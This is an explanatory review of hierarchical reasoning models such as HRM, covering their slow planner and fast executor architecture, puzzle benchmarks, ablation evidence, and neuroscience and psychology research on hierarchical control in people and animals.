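# Hierarchical reasoning models with a slow planner and a fast executor

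## Slow planners, fast executors and how they are tested

A hierarchical reasoning model is an AI system that divides problem solving between two parts running at different speeds. The slow part plans by choosing a direction and keeping to it for a while. The fast part carries out the plan, taking many small steps before the slow part changes direction. The best-known example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a fairly small neural network that Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) and justified by analogy with the brain.

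In a hard Sudoku, a solver may fill every cell that the rules force and still have forty empty cells, so it has to guess. The planner picks a cell that can hold only a 4 or a 7 and assumes the 4. The executor then works out the consequences. The 4 rules out other 4s in the row, which leaves a neighbouring cell with one candidate, which forces a third cell, and so on until the grid is full or a column contains two 6s. The executor takes dozens of these fast steps before the planner makes its next slow decision, which is whether to keep the 4 or go back and try the 7.

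This is how HRM's designers picture the division of work. Nobody programs these roles into the network, which learns from puzzles paired with their solutions, so experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network divides the work this way and whether doing so helps it solve more puzzles.

### Layers, loops and latent reasoning

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers using its parameters, which are values that training adjusts in small steps to reduce the network's error. HRM has 27 million parameters. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a stack of layers in which each position (a word in a sentence, a cell in a Sudoku) can use information from other positions.

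An ordinary transformer runs its stack of layers once per output, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. Wang and colleagues found that this limit matters on hard Sudoku. Adding layers improved a transformer's accuracy while widening it did not, but even very deep transformers were far from solving every puzzle in the set.

Two common ways around the cap are chain of thought, in which a language model writes its intermediate steps as text and reads them back, and recurrence, in which a network runs the same layers again on their own output. The numbers carried from one run to the next are the network's state. The number of layers a signal passes through, counting repeats, is the effective depth. Eight layers run sixteen times have an effective depth of 128 but need only the parameters of eight. HRM uses recurrence for latent reasoning, meaning computation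 that stays in these states and never becomes text.

A recurrent network can repeatedly update one state with one set of layers, without separate slow and fast levels. This flat recurrence is the natural alternative to HRM, and much of the dispute about the model is over whether two levels do better than one loop.

### Three families of system

The first family puts both parts inside one network. In HRM, a low-level module updates several times, then a high-level module updates once from the result, and the pattern repeats. The two modules exchange lists of numbers and train together on the final answer, so if there is a plan, nobody can read it directly. The design has since spread beyond puzzles. *LoopVL* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) builds a model for images and text from a 16-layer fast module and a 16-layer slow one. The fast module runs three times for each run of the slow one,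 and the whole cycle runs twice, so the 32 stored layers produce 128 layer calls.

Planner-executor systems work at the level of whole language models. In one call, a model writes a plan in ordinary words, and further calls or separate agents carry it out. To arrange a trip, the planner might list flights, a hotel and a visa, and an executor would then handle each item using a web browser. A person can read and correct the plan, or swap in a different executor.

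The third family is controllers for agents and robots. A robot arm's motors need new commands many times a second, but the choice of which cup to pick up can stay the same for several seconds. A slow controller therefore sets a goal and a fast one turns it into movement. The physical task gives a reason to use two speeds, which Sudoku does not obviously do.

Evidence from one family of models applies poorly to the others. For example, a written plan may help a language model because the model can check and revise the text, a benefit that HRM's internal state doesn't offer.

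### The three puzzle benchmarks

Most of the evidence on HRM and its relatives comes from three sets of puzzles.

Wang and colleagues compiled Sudoku-Extreme because the usual collections were too easy. Elementary techniques solve every puzzle in the most popular one, and puzzles with the minimum of 17 clues look hard but can often be solved directly. To measure difficulty, they ran a fast solver program and counted how often it had to back out of a guess. It did so an average of 22 times per puzzle on Sudoku-Extreme, against 0.45 on a recent handmade set. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. Training uses only 1,000 puzzles, though swapping digits or bands of rows makes many variants of each. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained on 1,000 altered copies of every puzzle and tested on 422,786 other puzzles.

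Maze-Hard consists of 30 by 30 grids in which the model must mark the shortest route from start to goal. Wang and colleagues kept only mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110 steps and used 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. A valid but longer route counts as a failure.

In ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, followed by a new "before" grid. The solver has to infer the rule and gets two attempts at producing the matching "after" grid. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, distinguishes public tasks from a semi-private set that ARC Prize keeps offline to verify claims. The work on HRM uses two versions, ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 2025.

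The puzzles also differ in how much sequential work they need. Wang and colleagues found that letting HRM run longer at test time raised its Sudoku accuracy considerably but barely changed its ARC results. They attributed the small change on ARC to its solutions needing only a few transformations. None of the three puzzles requires planning in the everyday sense. For example, a program that spreads outward from the start of a maze, one cell at a time in all directions, will find the shortest route without forming a plan. A network could learn something similar.

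### Earlier networks with several speeds or repeated layers

Networks with fast and slow parts are older than transformers. *A Clockwork RNN* (Koutník, Greff and colleagues, 2014) divides a recurrent network into modules with fixed clock periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A module runs only when its period divides the current time step, and otherwise holds its last output. At step 6, for example, only the modules with periods 1 and 2 run. Slow modules supply context to fast ones but receive nothing back, whereas HRM's slow module updates from the fast module's result. In a test with recordings of 25 spoken words, the clockwork network misclassified 16.8%. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the better of the two other recurrent designs tested, misclassified 34.2%. All three networks had about the same number of parameters, and Koutník and colleagues trained each one 100 times from different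 random starts.

Fixed clocks suit text badly, because words and phrases vary in length. *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung, Ahn and Bengio, 2016) lets the network learn when each layer should update. Every layer except the top one has a detector that outputs 0 or 1. When the detector fires, the layer passes the layer above a summary of what it has processed, then resets. Until then, the layer above copies its own state forward. Over one stretch of 270 characters, the bottom layer updated 270 times, the middle layer 56 times and the top layer 9 times, for a total of 335 updates, compared with 810 for an ordinary three-layer network. The lowest detector tended to fire at the spaces between words, although the network was trained without labels for word boundaries.

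So a slow level can pick up real structure, at least in data that has it, such as a stream of text in which letters form words and words form phrases. HRM, however, receives a Sudoku all at once, and its two levels make repeated passes over the same grid. It is much less clear whether those passes have any natural fast and slow rhythm.

The idea of processing one input repeatedly comes from another line of work. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) replaced the usual stack of distinct layers with one block applied repeatedly, revising every position each time. They also added learned halting, which lets the network stop early at some positions and continue at others. On simple reading-comprehension questions, the network averaged 2.3 passes when the answer depended on one fact and 3.8 when it depended on three. Researchers still build on this design. *Universal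 Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes a 3.2-million-parameter model that applies a single block up to 18 times. The Universal Transformer has no slow and fast levels, whereas HRM combines this kind of repetition with the older idea of several speeds.

### What a good score leaves open

When both are trained on the same 1,000 Sudokus, HRM solves many of the hard test puzzles and an eight-layer transformer of the same size solves none. The hierarchy might explain this gap, but so might any of several other differences. HRM also loops, is graded on each of a series of successive answers, learns when to stop, and uses a training shortcut that an ordinary transformer doesn't need. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the hierarchy is responsible, reporting that a recurrent transformer without the two levels slightly outscored HRM on Sudoku-Extreme.

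Comparing published models does not settle the matter either. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* that HRM and two successors, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) and the Universal Reasoning Model, differ all at once in architecture, training procedure and how far the error signal travels back through the loop. The last difference alone can have a large effect. When they trained one architecture on arithmetic puzzles and varied only which updates received the error signal, two settings that covered the same number of updates scored 17.88% and 71.16% on puzzles unlike those in training, each in a single run. An effect of that size could easily be mistaken for the benefit of a better design.

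Other factors may also explain scores on ARC-AGI. HRM answers up to 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of each task and then takes a vote. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of TRM's score comes from its architecture and how much from such extra computation or from knowledge tied to particular tasks.

An ablation tests how much a component contributes to a model's performance by removing or replacing it, keeping everything else the same, and measuring what changes. ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters, and kept the same training pipeline. HRM kept a modest lead once the model was refining its answers, but it also did more computation than the transformer, which might explain the lead.

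When removing part of a model lowers its accuracy, the drop is hard to interpret because the remaining parts may have been tuned to work with the missing one. When TRM's creator, Jolicoeur-Martineau, cut the model from two states to one, Sudoku accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass and colleagues later beat the two-state version with a single state, after changing how that state updates and which part of it produces the answer. The first experiment therefore showed that TRM as built needed its second state, but not that every good model would need one.

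Matched-compute tests control for extra computation by giving the models being compared the same amount. Dehghani and colleagues ran an early check of this sort. Their model with learned halting averaged about eight passes on a word-prediction test and beat a version fixed at six. The extra passes alone might have explained the win, so they also trained versions fixed at eight and nine passes. Both did better than the six-pass version, but neither matched the model with learned halting.

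A looped network can use more compute than another network with the same number of parameters. Qian and colleagues compared LoopVL with a 32-layer transformer that stores as many layers but runs each of them once. LoopVL scored higher on all eight benchmarks, but used about 2.7 times as much computation in training. This is decent evidence for looping but almost none for separating slow and fast levels, since a flat loop might have gained just as much. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a fair flat rival would have to be trained separately. They also note that models can make the same number of layer calls and still perform different computations. For example, three fast updates under one fixed plan differ from three updates with the plan changing each time. A matched test is informative because it can vary only the order of the updates.

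Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, came close to that ideal with language models. Their looped networks store 28 transformer blocks and execute 112. For comparison, they trained an ordinary 28-block transformer, which matches the stored parameters, and an ordinary 112-block one, which matches the depth. The first comparison shows how much extra passes help, and the second how much reusing layers hurts. To test the hierarchy itself, they compared two versions with the same looped section, applied eight times, and the same parameter count and training data. One version used all eight applications to update a single state, while the other used six for a low-level state and two for a high-level state. The results were mixed, and because both levels shared the same layers, the test does not cover HRM's use of separate modules. Huang and colleagues also have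 not yet repeated their runs from different random starts, so a gap of a point or two between the versions could be chance.

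## Evidence for hierarchical control in people and animals

In *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes*, Badre and Desrochers (2019) use the example of making coffee to explain hierarchical control. The task takes dozens of small movements, but a person keeps one overall goal in mind for several minutes while starting and finishing subgoals, such as grinding the beans and pouring the water.

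Psychologists developed the idea of hierarchical control against the view that each movement in a sequence triggers the next. Karl Lashley argued in *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951) that a pianist's fingers move too fast for the feel of one keystroke to prompt the next, so the brain must prepare the order of a passage beforehand. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), Miller, Galanter and Pribram proposed that such plans are built from loops that test a condition, act if it fails, and test again. Someone hammering a nail checks whether the head is flush, strikes if it isn't, and repeats this until it is. Each strike contains smaller loops for raising and lowering the hammer.

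*What Is the Nature of the Hierarchical Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex?* (Badre, 2024) reviews several more recent experiments suggesting that people organise tasks in levels. People slow down more when they switch high-level rules than when they switch low-level ones. They learn a set of rules faster by trial and error if it has a hierarchical structure, and they impose such a structure even when it brings no immediate advantage and may take extra effort. They also work on several levels in parallel, so they can start on a low-level decision before finishing the one above it.

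### Imaging frontal cortex as rules become more abstract

Researchers looking for the brain basis of hierarchical control have focused on the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. The premotor and motor areas, which prepare and produce movements, lie behind it. Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

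Koechlin and colleagues (2003) compared control based on a stimulus, on its context, and on an earlier event (episodic control). The review *The prefrontal cortex* illustrates the difference with a doorbell. When the bell rings at home, you open the door. At a friend's house, you leave the door to the friend, unless the friend asked you beforehand to let the guests in. The more a task relied on context or earlier events, the further forward the activity extended from premotor cortex. Koechlin and colleagues also estimated how the regions affected one another. In the episodic task, the frontmost region they studied had more influence on the middle one. In the context task, the middle region influenced the area around premotor cortex.

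Badre and D'Esposito (2007) used four tasks with increasingly abstract rules (described in Vogelsang and D'Esposito, 2018, *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops*). In the simplest, the colour of a square told participants which button to press. In the second, the colour told them which feature of an object to respond to, such as a particular orientation. In the third, it told them whether to compare two objects by shape or by texture. In the most abstract task, the meaning of the colours changed between blocks of trials, so yellow might mean comparing shapes in one block and orientations in another. Each step up in abstraction activated a region further forward, from premotor cortex to the frontal pole. Every task also had easier and harder versions, so Badre and D'Esposito could separate the effects of abstraction from those of difficulty.

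The wider literature supports this back-to-front pattern. Abdallah and colleagues (2022) analysed 14,371 fMRI studies to find which other brain areas tend to be active along with each point in lateral prefrontal cortex. According to Badre, position from back to front accounted for about 40% of the variation, twice as much as position from top to bottom.

Researchers are less sure what changes along the axis, because more abstract rules usually also require people to remember things for longer and combine more features. Badre considers whether the axis reflects the number of nested conditions in a rule, a shift from outside cues to memory, or a shift from present to future behaviour, and finds problems with the first two. A standard laboratory task in which a digit determines which letters matter has clearly nested rules, yet it has given inconsistent results. Some researchers, including John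 Duncan, doubt that the cortex is organised along such an axis and regard much of this region as a general resource for demanding tasks.

*The hierarchical organization of the lateral prefrontal cortex* (Nee and D'Esposito, 2016) provides the best evidence for a shift from present to future between the back and front of this region. Its 24 participants judged whether each letter followed the previous one in the word "tablet", or whether each location came next in tracing a star. In some blocks they had to start the sequence again, in others to remember their place while rejecting distractors, and in others to do both. Activity at the back correlated with response times during these subtasks (0.69), but not with response times on the trial that followed (0.04). At the front, the correlations were 0.06 during the subtasks and 0.31 on the following trial. Activity in the middle was related to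 both. The front was active in both the easiest condition (remembering a place) and the hardest (the combined one), so difficulty alone can't explain its activity.

### Lesions and brain stimulation

Imaging can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task needs it. In *Hierarchical cognitive control deficits following damage to the human frontal lobe*, Badre and colleagues (2009) gave the four colour tasks to 12 patients with frontal damage. The chance of a deficit on any one task was 62%. It rose to 91% if the patient had a deficit at a more concrete level, but only to 76%, a weak effect, if the patient had one at a more abstract level. Azuar and colleagues (2014) gave Koechlin's tasks to 26 patients and found a similar pattern. Patients with premotor damage did worse than healthy people at all three levels, those with damage in the middle did worse at the upper two,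 and those with damage at the front did worse only at the most abstract.

A control hierarchy would produce this asymmetry, but so would a simple chain of processing steps. Following an abstract rule still requires selecting a response, so damage to the regions that select responses would impair performance on every task, even if the front regions never directed the ones behind them.

Magnetic stimulation can briefly disturb a healthy brain region, so researchers can compare several regions in the same person. In *Causal evidence for lateral prefrontal cortex dynamics supporting cognitive control*, Nee and D'Esposito (2017) repeated the letter and star tasks and stimulated sites at the back, middle and front of lateral prefrontal cortex, with a touch-processing area as a control. Stimulation at the back impaired spatial performance relative to verbal performance. Stimulation in the middle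 slowed people when the verbal task required a change of rule, and stimulation at the frontal pole led to more errors when people had to remember their place. Most of these results matched the predictions, but stimulation at the back also caused errors in remembering their place. The model of connections from the 2016 experiment had not predicted this, and Nee and D'Esposito had to add a pathway to account for it.

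Another experiment shows that the front region matters more at some points in a task than at others. Desrochers and colleagues (2015) gave participants a repeating sequence of judgements, such as colour, colour, shape, shape, with nothing on the screen to mark their place. Activity near the frontal pole rose over the four steps, and single magnetic pulses there caused more errors towards the end. The same rise appeared in later experiments, both when clues revealed the current task and when participants only had to follow the order of some images. Badre and Desrochers suggest that the region gives access to the overall plan near the end of a sequence. If it held the plan continuously, disrupting it should have done similar harm at every step.

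### Which region is at the top

Early theories put the frontal pole at the top of the hierarchy because the most abstract tasks activated it. Badre and Nee (2018), in *Frontal Cortex and the Hierarchical Control of Behavior*, placed the top further back, in the mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They divided the lateral frontal lobe into a back zone for simple responses, a middle zone for choosing rules by context, and a front zone for what they call schematic control, which draws on memories, future tasks and alternatives to the present one. The middle zone receives information from both the front zone and the senses.

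They define "top" differently, reasoning that a controller should influence other regions more than those regions influence it. To estimate these influences from fMRI data, Nee and D'Esposito compared 99 mathematical models of the connections between regions. In the best model, outgoing minus incoming influence increased from the back of lateral prefrontal cortex to the middle, then dropped sharply at the frontal pole. Goulas and colleagues (2014) found a similar peak by tracing nerve connections in macaques, although the monkey's frontal pole may not correspond to the same area in humans.

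The estimates call for some caution because this method can only identify which of the tested models fits best. The 2016 experiment also found that people with a stronger hierarchy by this measure scored higher on tests of memory and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.61. The peak in the middle replicated in the 2017 sample, but this correlation did not. The trend was in the opposite direction, and Nee and D'Esposito concluded that the original correlation may have been a false positive.

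Vogelsang and D'Esposito reconcile the two views by distinguishing a hierarchy of representation, with the frontal pole at the top, from a hierarchy of control, with the middle region at the top. A 2025 review, *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, likewise accepts that several hierarchies can coexist in the same tissue. It proposes that the middle region adjusts how the frontal pole breaks down complicated information, for example when someone weighs the sights, travel times and costs of a trip. If that is right, the middle region directs the region with the most abstract information.

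Vaidya and Badre (2022) propose a division closer to that between planner and executor. They suggest that a network including the hippocampus and the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobe stores a task as a map of how its states relate, which is useful for planning. The lateral frontal network would store the same knowledge as instructions for particular situations. For example, the first network would store the fact that adding coagulant to boiling soy milk makes tofu, and the second would store the instruction to add coagulant once the soy milk is boiling. In this account the two systems store knowledge in different formats but need not run at different speeds. Badre wrote in 2024 that testing the idea still required experiments designed to separate planning from execution. He also found that researchers had not tested the frontal hierarchy thoroughly in animals, and that the available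 recordings showed no large qualitative differences between cells along the axis.

### How the brain could hold a goal steady

Hierarchical control requires holding a goal fixed while the steps towards it change. Frank and O'Reilly (2006) proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as gates on working memory. An input gate lets new information into memory, and an output gate lets stored information affect behaviour. Reward signals carried by the brain chemical dopamine train the gates. For example, one loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia could hold the goal of making a sandwich while another updated the current step, such as slicing the bread.

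The anatomy partly fits this proposal. Verstynen and colleagues (2012) used brain scans to trace connections from the frontal lobe to the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia. Vogelsang and D'Esposito report that areas at the front of the lobe connected to both the front and the back of the striatum, while areas at the back of the lobe connected only to the back of the striatum. High-level loops could therefore influence low-level gates more than the reverse. But according to Badre, the evidence linking these loops to several levels of gating is incomplete.

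In this model, the slow level changes when a learned gate opens, so its pace depends on the task. The model most resembles Chung and colleagues' design among artificial networks with several speeds. In that design, detectors learn when to update the next layer. Networks with fixed clock periods don't learn when to update.

### Slow and fast activity across the cortex

Other research measures how quickly neural activity changes, regardless of what it represents. A brain area's intrinsic timescale describes how long its spontaneous fluctuations last. Researchers record the activity and calculate the correlation between its level at one moment and its level a time *t* later. This correlation usually falls roughly in proportion to e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the intrinsic timescale. After 300 milliseconds, about 5% of the correlation remains if τ is 100 milliseconds, and about 37% remains if τ is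 300 milliseconds.

Murray and colleagues (2014) applied this measure to recordings from several areas of the macaque cortex. Timescales ranged from under 100 milliseconds in sensory areas to roughly 300 in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention* (2023) cites later studies that found a similar ordering in people, using electrodes on the brain and fMRI. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports that switching off different areas in mice disrupted the use of evidence over different spans of time. All the tested areas seemed to contribute to gathering evidence, so they did not divide neatly into planners and executors.

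A brain area's temporal receptive window is how far back in time earlier input can still affect its response. Hasson and colleagues (2008) cut silent films into pieces of about 4, 12 or 36 seconds and showed them in shuffled order. If an area's activity follows the same pattern across viewers despite the shuffling, the area must depend only on the last few moments. Early visual areas behaved like this, while some higher areas responded consistently only when stretches of about 36 seconds stayed intact. Lerner and colleagues (2011) did the same with a spoken story, shuffling its words, sentences or paragraphs. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* summarises their finding that auditory cortex processed information over short timescales, and parietal and frontal areas over long ones.

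Later work with other films supports this ordering. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* draws on an experiment in which 12 people watched a film intact, in pieces of 0.5 to 1.6 seconds, and in pieces of 7.1 to 22.3 seconds. Areas were classed as having short windows if their responses matched across viewers in all three versions. *A versatile software package for inter-subject correlation based analyses of fMRI* describes a different group of 12 who watched 36 minutes of the film *Crash*. Their responses matched in visual areas at every frequency of the fMRI signal, but in frontal areas only at the two lowest.

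"Slow" therefore means hundreds of milliseconds on one measure and tens of seconds on the other. An area that is slow on either measure need not be a planner. Films and stories have words inside sentences and sentences inside scenes, so an area could have a long window simply because it follows the larger units.

Timescales also vary a lot within single areas. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* (2020) notes that even the anterior cingulate cortex, the slowest area in Murray's ordering, contains many fast neurons. In *Neural Intrinsic Timescales in the Macaque Dorsal Premotor Cortex*, Cirillo, Fascianelli and colleagues (2018) studied two macaques' premotor cortex, which is near the motor end of the frontal lobe. Neurons there with longer timescales tended to carry more information about the location of a response during a delay. The widest range comes from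 zebrafish larvae. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (2022) reports that neurons' activity in a brainstem circuit that controls eye position took between 0.5 and 50 seconds to decay, sometimes within one animal. These neurons keep the eyes steady, which involves no planning. The same review found no study that had directly tested whether multiple neural timescales produce the nested structure of natural behaviour.

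Different measures rank different brain areas highest. The anterior cingulate cortex is the slowest of the areas Murray and colleagues measured, the frontal pole is associated with the most abstract tasks, and the mid-dorsolateral cortex has the greatest outgoing influence. A designer who describes the brain's highest level as slow, abstract and in control is therefore combining findings about three different areas.

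### Theta and gamma rhythms

Wang and colleagues cite two of the brain's electrical rhythms, slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100), in support of separate timescales, but they add that HRM's modules do not correspond to particular frequencies. Researchers agree that both rhythms occur and that they can be linked, with gamma activity growing and shrinking at particular points in the theta cycle.

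The most relevant evidence for frontal control comes from Voytek and colleagues (2015), who recorded directly from the brains of four epilepsy patients performing two of Badre and D'Esposito's tasks. When the rules were more abstract, theta waves in prefrontal cortex and in the premotor and motor areas became more synchronised, and the link between theta and gamma grew stronger. Vogelsang and D'Esposito explain that the timing of prefrontal theta predicted the strength of motor gamma better than motor theta predicted prefrontal gamma. This suggests that influence runs from front to back. But four patients is a very small sample, and Badre and Desrochers point out that averaging over two large groups of electrodes makes it hard to tell which regions were responsible.

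Researchers also disagree about how to interpret such links. Aru and colleagues (2015) warn in *Untangling Cross-Frequency Coupling in Neuroscience* that a slow wave with sharp peaks can look like a slow rhythm coupled to a fast one, because frequency analysis of a sharp peak produces high frequencies. High-frequency activity recorded from the brain's surface may also reflect many neurons firing without a regular rhythm.

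Even if the link is real, the theta rhythm is far too fast to be the rate at which plans change, though it might help brain regions communicate. Each theta cycle lasts only an eighth to a quarter of a second, while someone making coffee keeps the goal for several minutes, or well over a thousand cycles.

### The objection that one network is enough

The strongest challenge to hierarchical controllers came from a neural network much like those in the current dispute over HRM. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) argued that behaviour can look hierarchical without a hierarchy producing it. Earlier models had a separate unit for each routine, or schema, with a unit for making coffee above units for adding sugar and stirring. Botvinick and Plaut instead trained one recurrent network, in which no unit stood for a goal or subtask, to make coffee and tea. At each step,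 the network received a description of what the simulated person could see and was holding, combined it with its own previous state, and produced the next action.

The network learned both routines. Its state carried enough information about earlier actions to distinguish adding sugar to coffee from adding sugar to tea, but the two were represented similarly enough that what it learned about one could apply to the other. When Botvinick and Plaut added a little random noise to this state, the network made slips like those of distracted people, such as skipping a subtask or drifting into the wrong routine. More noise produced disorganised behaviour resembling that of some patients with brain damage.

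The model also predicted, counterintuitively, that an interruption in the middle of a subtask would cause more slips at the next decision point than one at the end of the subtask, just before the decision. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed this by having people make coffee repeatedly with frequent interruptions. In the network, information about the overall task is weakest in the middle of a subtask, where the next action hardly depends on it, so a disturbance there does more damage.

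Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, defended their hierarchical model, in which active schemas compete for control and several schemas can serve one goal. For example, a schema for using a sugar bowl and one for using a packet could both serve the goal of sweetening coffee. Botvinick and Plaut had held that, at least in routine behaviour, goals and schemas describe what people do but do not cause it. Cooper and Shallice ran further simulations that exposed difficulties with Botvinick and Plaut's recurrent network, and concluded that people need explicit goals and schemas.

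Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that their critics had mistaken superficial details of one implementation for basic limits of the theory. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* objects that the network learns in an implausible way and cannot explain why human behaviour is directed at goals, and suggests learning from reward to fix both problems. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to new circumstances, which is hard to explain if they had learned only which steps tend to follow one another.

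Neither side clearly won the debate. The recurrent network showed that nested behaviour, and even human-like slips, can come from one state with no built-in levels. It did much less to explain how people change a routine to suit a new purpose. The frontal-lobe experiments mostly tested rules that participants had just learned, so they don't refute a claim about well-practised routines. A trained network could also develop levels that weren't built in, by representing long-lasting and short-lived information in different parts of the same state.

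### How people choose subgoals

A hierarchy is useful only if it divides a task in the right places. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014), a later paper that Botvinick co-wrote, defines the best hierarchy as the one that makes it easiest to learn a whole set of related tasks. Suppose a person often walks between rooms in two halves of a building joined by a single door. Reaching the door is a good subgoal because many routes share it, so the person can reuse what they learned about getting there. In four experiments, people tended to discover the divisions that were best by this definition.

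Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) put more weight on the effort of planning in *Humans Decompose Tasks by Trading Off Utility and Computational Cost*. In their theory, people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed to find a route without making the route much worse. They worked out the theory's predictions for 11,117 networks of connected locations, then tested 806 people on 30 of them. The theory matched people's choices better than the rival accounts, including Solway's. An even closer match came from the simple rule of choosing the location that lies on the largest share of shortest routes between other locations.

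In both theories, the value of a subgoal depends on the problem and on how the planner searches, not on how fast a brain area fluctuates. If no location lies on many routes, or if finding a route already takes little computation, an extra level may save very little.

### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theory divides thought into quick, automatic judgements (System 1) and slower, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Daniel Kahneman popularized the terms in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, and they have to check the sum to find that it costs 5 cents.

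The distinction between System 1 and System 2 concerns how someone reaches an answer, so the two systems are not equivalent to the executor and the planner. Carrying out a plan can take slow, deliberate effort, as when a beginner threads a needle, and an experienced driver can apply an abstract rule about right of way in a fraction of a second. Wang and colleagues use the two systems to motivate HRM's learned decision about when to stop, not its division into slow and fast modules.

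Many psychologists doubt that the mind has separate fast and slow systems. In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that the properties of being fast, unconscious, unintentional and uncontrollable often occur apart. Skilled typing, for example, is fast and nearly effortless but also intentional. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people for a first answer to the bat-and-ball problem under time pressure and while they did a memory task, then let them reconsider. People whose final answer was correct had often given it the first time, so they had not needed slow reasoning to correct their intuition.

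Defenders of dual-process theory have narrowed it in response. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) define deliberate thought by its use of working memory and its ability to consider hypothetical situations. They say that it is often slow, but they don't make slowness part of the definition. This version is easier to defend but gives even less reason to build a network from a slow module and a fast one.

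### What the findings can justify in a design

The brain research gives designers good reason to try models that hold some information steady while other information changes. It also supports communication in both directions, because the middle of lateral prefrontal cortex both influences the areas behind it and receives input from them. A planner that updates from the executor's results therefore fits the evidence better than one that ignores them.

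A fixed schedule, in which the slow part updates after a set number of fast steps, has much weaker support. Miller, Galanter and Pribram's loops end when a condition is met, and the proposed gates in the basal ganglia open when past learning favors opening them. People also work on several levels in parallel, whereas HRM's high-level module waits for a series of low-level updates to finish. A fixed schedule may still be a sensible engineering choice, but the designer has to justify it by its simplicity and ease of training.

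The findings don't specifically support two levels either. Badre and Nee describe three zones with further divisions inside one of them, and intrinsic timescales vary among neurons in the same area. A designer could cite these results to support three modules, or one network whose units change at many speeds. The findings also don't show whether the levels should have separate parameters, since Botvinick and Plaut's single network reproduced much of routine behaviour.

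Brain experiments cannot show whether copying any of these features would make a network trained on 1,000 puzzles better at Sudoku, even if they explained human control perfectly. Most participants in the frontal-lobe studies followed rules that the experimenters had already arranged in levels, and the film and story experiments used material with a structure in time, but a puzzle grid provides neither levels of rules nor a structure in time.

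## How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model computes and learns

HRM uses two small transformers, a slow one and a fast one it guides, that take turns updating their states. An input network converts the puzzle into numbers the transformers can process, and an output network converts their result into an answer. All four components start with random parameters and learn together.

### From a grid to numbers and back

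HRM receives a Sudoku as a sequence of 81 symbols, one for each cell, with a special symbol for blanks. The input network, f_I, replaces each symbol with a list of 512 numbers. Training adjusts these lists along with the rest of the model.

The low-level module, f_L, and the high-level module, f_H, each keep a state of 512 numbers per cell, or 41,472 numbers for a Sudoku grid. Each update revises all the cells at once, rather than going from the first cell to the last the way a language model works through a sentence.

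The output network, f_O, uses the high-level state to calculate a probability for every possible symbol in every cell. If a cell gets 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 7, the answer has a 4 there. It fills in the given cells the same way as the blank ones. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, point out that nothing in the architecture preserves the clues, so the network has to learn to copy them and sometimes gets them wrong.

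Wang and colleagues drew the starting values for both states at random once, then used the same values for every puzzle throughout training.

### The two update rules

Let *i* count the low-level updates, and let x stand for the puzzle after the input network has converted it. The low-level rule is:

z_L(i) = f_L( z_L(i−1) + z_H(i−1) + x )

The first term is the low-level module's previous state, which carries forward the work done so far. The second is the high-level state, which stays constant throughout a cycle and gives the low-level module context. The third is the puzzle, which the rule adds at every update so that the clues remain available. The module passes the sum of the three through its four layers, and the output becomes its new state.

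The high-level rule applies only when *i* is a multiple of T, the number of low-level updates in a cycle:

z_H(i) = f_H( z_H(i−1) + z_L(i) )

At all other steps, the high-level state doesn't change, so z_H(i) = z_H(i−1). When the high-level module does update its state, it combines its previous state with the low-level module's latest state. This update doesn't take the puzzle as an input, so information about the clues reaches the high-level module only through the low-level state.

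Wang and colleagues state the rules more generally and explain separately that they combine the inputs by adding them. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, write out the sums as above. Addition is simple, but it gives each module only the total. If one state contributes 3 at some position and the other contributes −1, the module receives 2 and cannot directly recover the parts. The network therefore has to learn to represent different kinds of information so that they remain distinguishable after being added. Wang and colleagues suggest that learned gates, which control how much of each input gets through, might work better, but leave this for later work.

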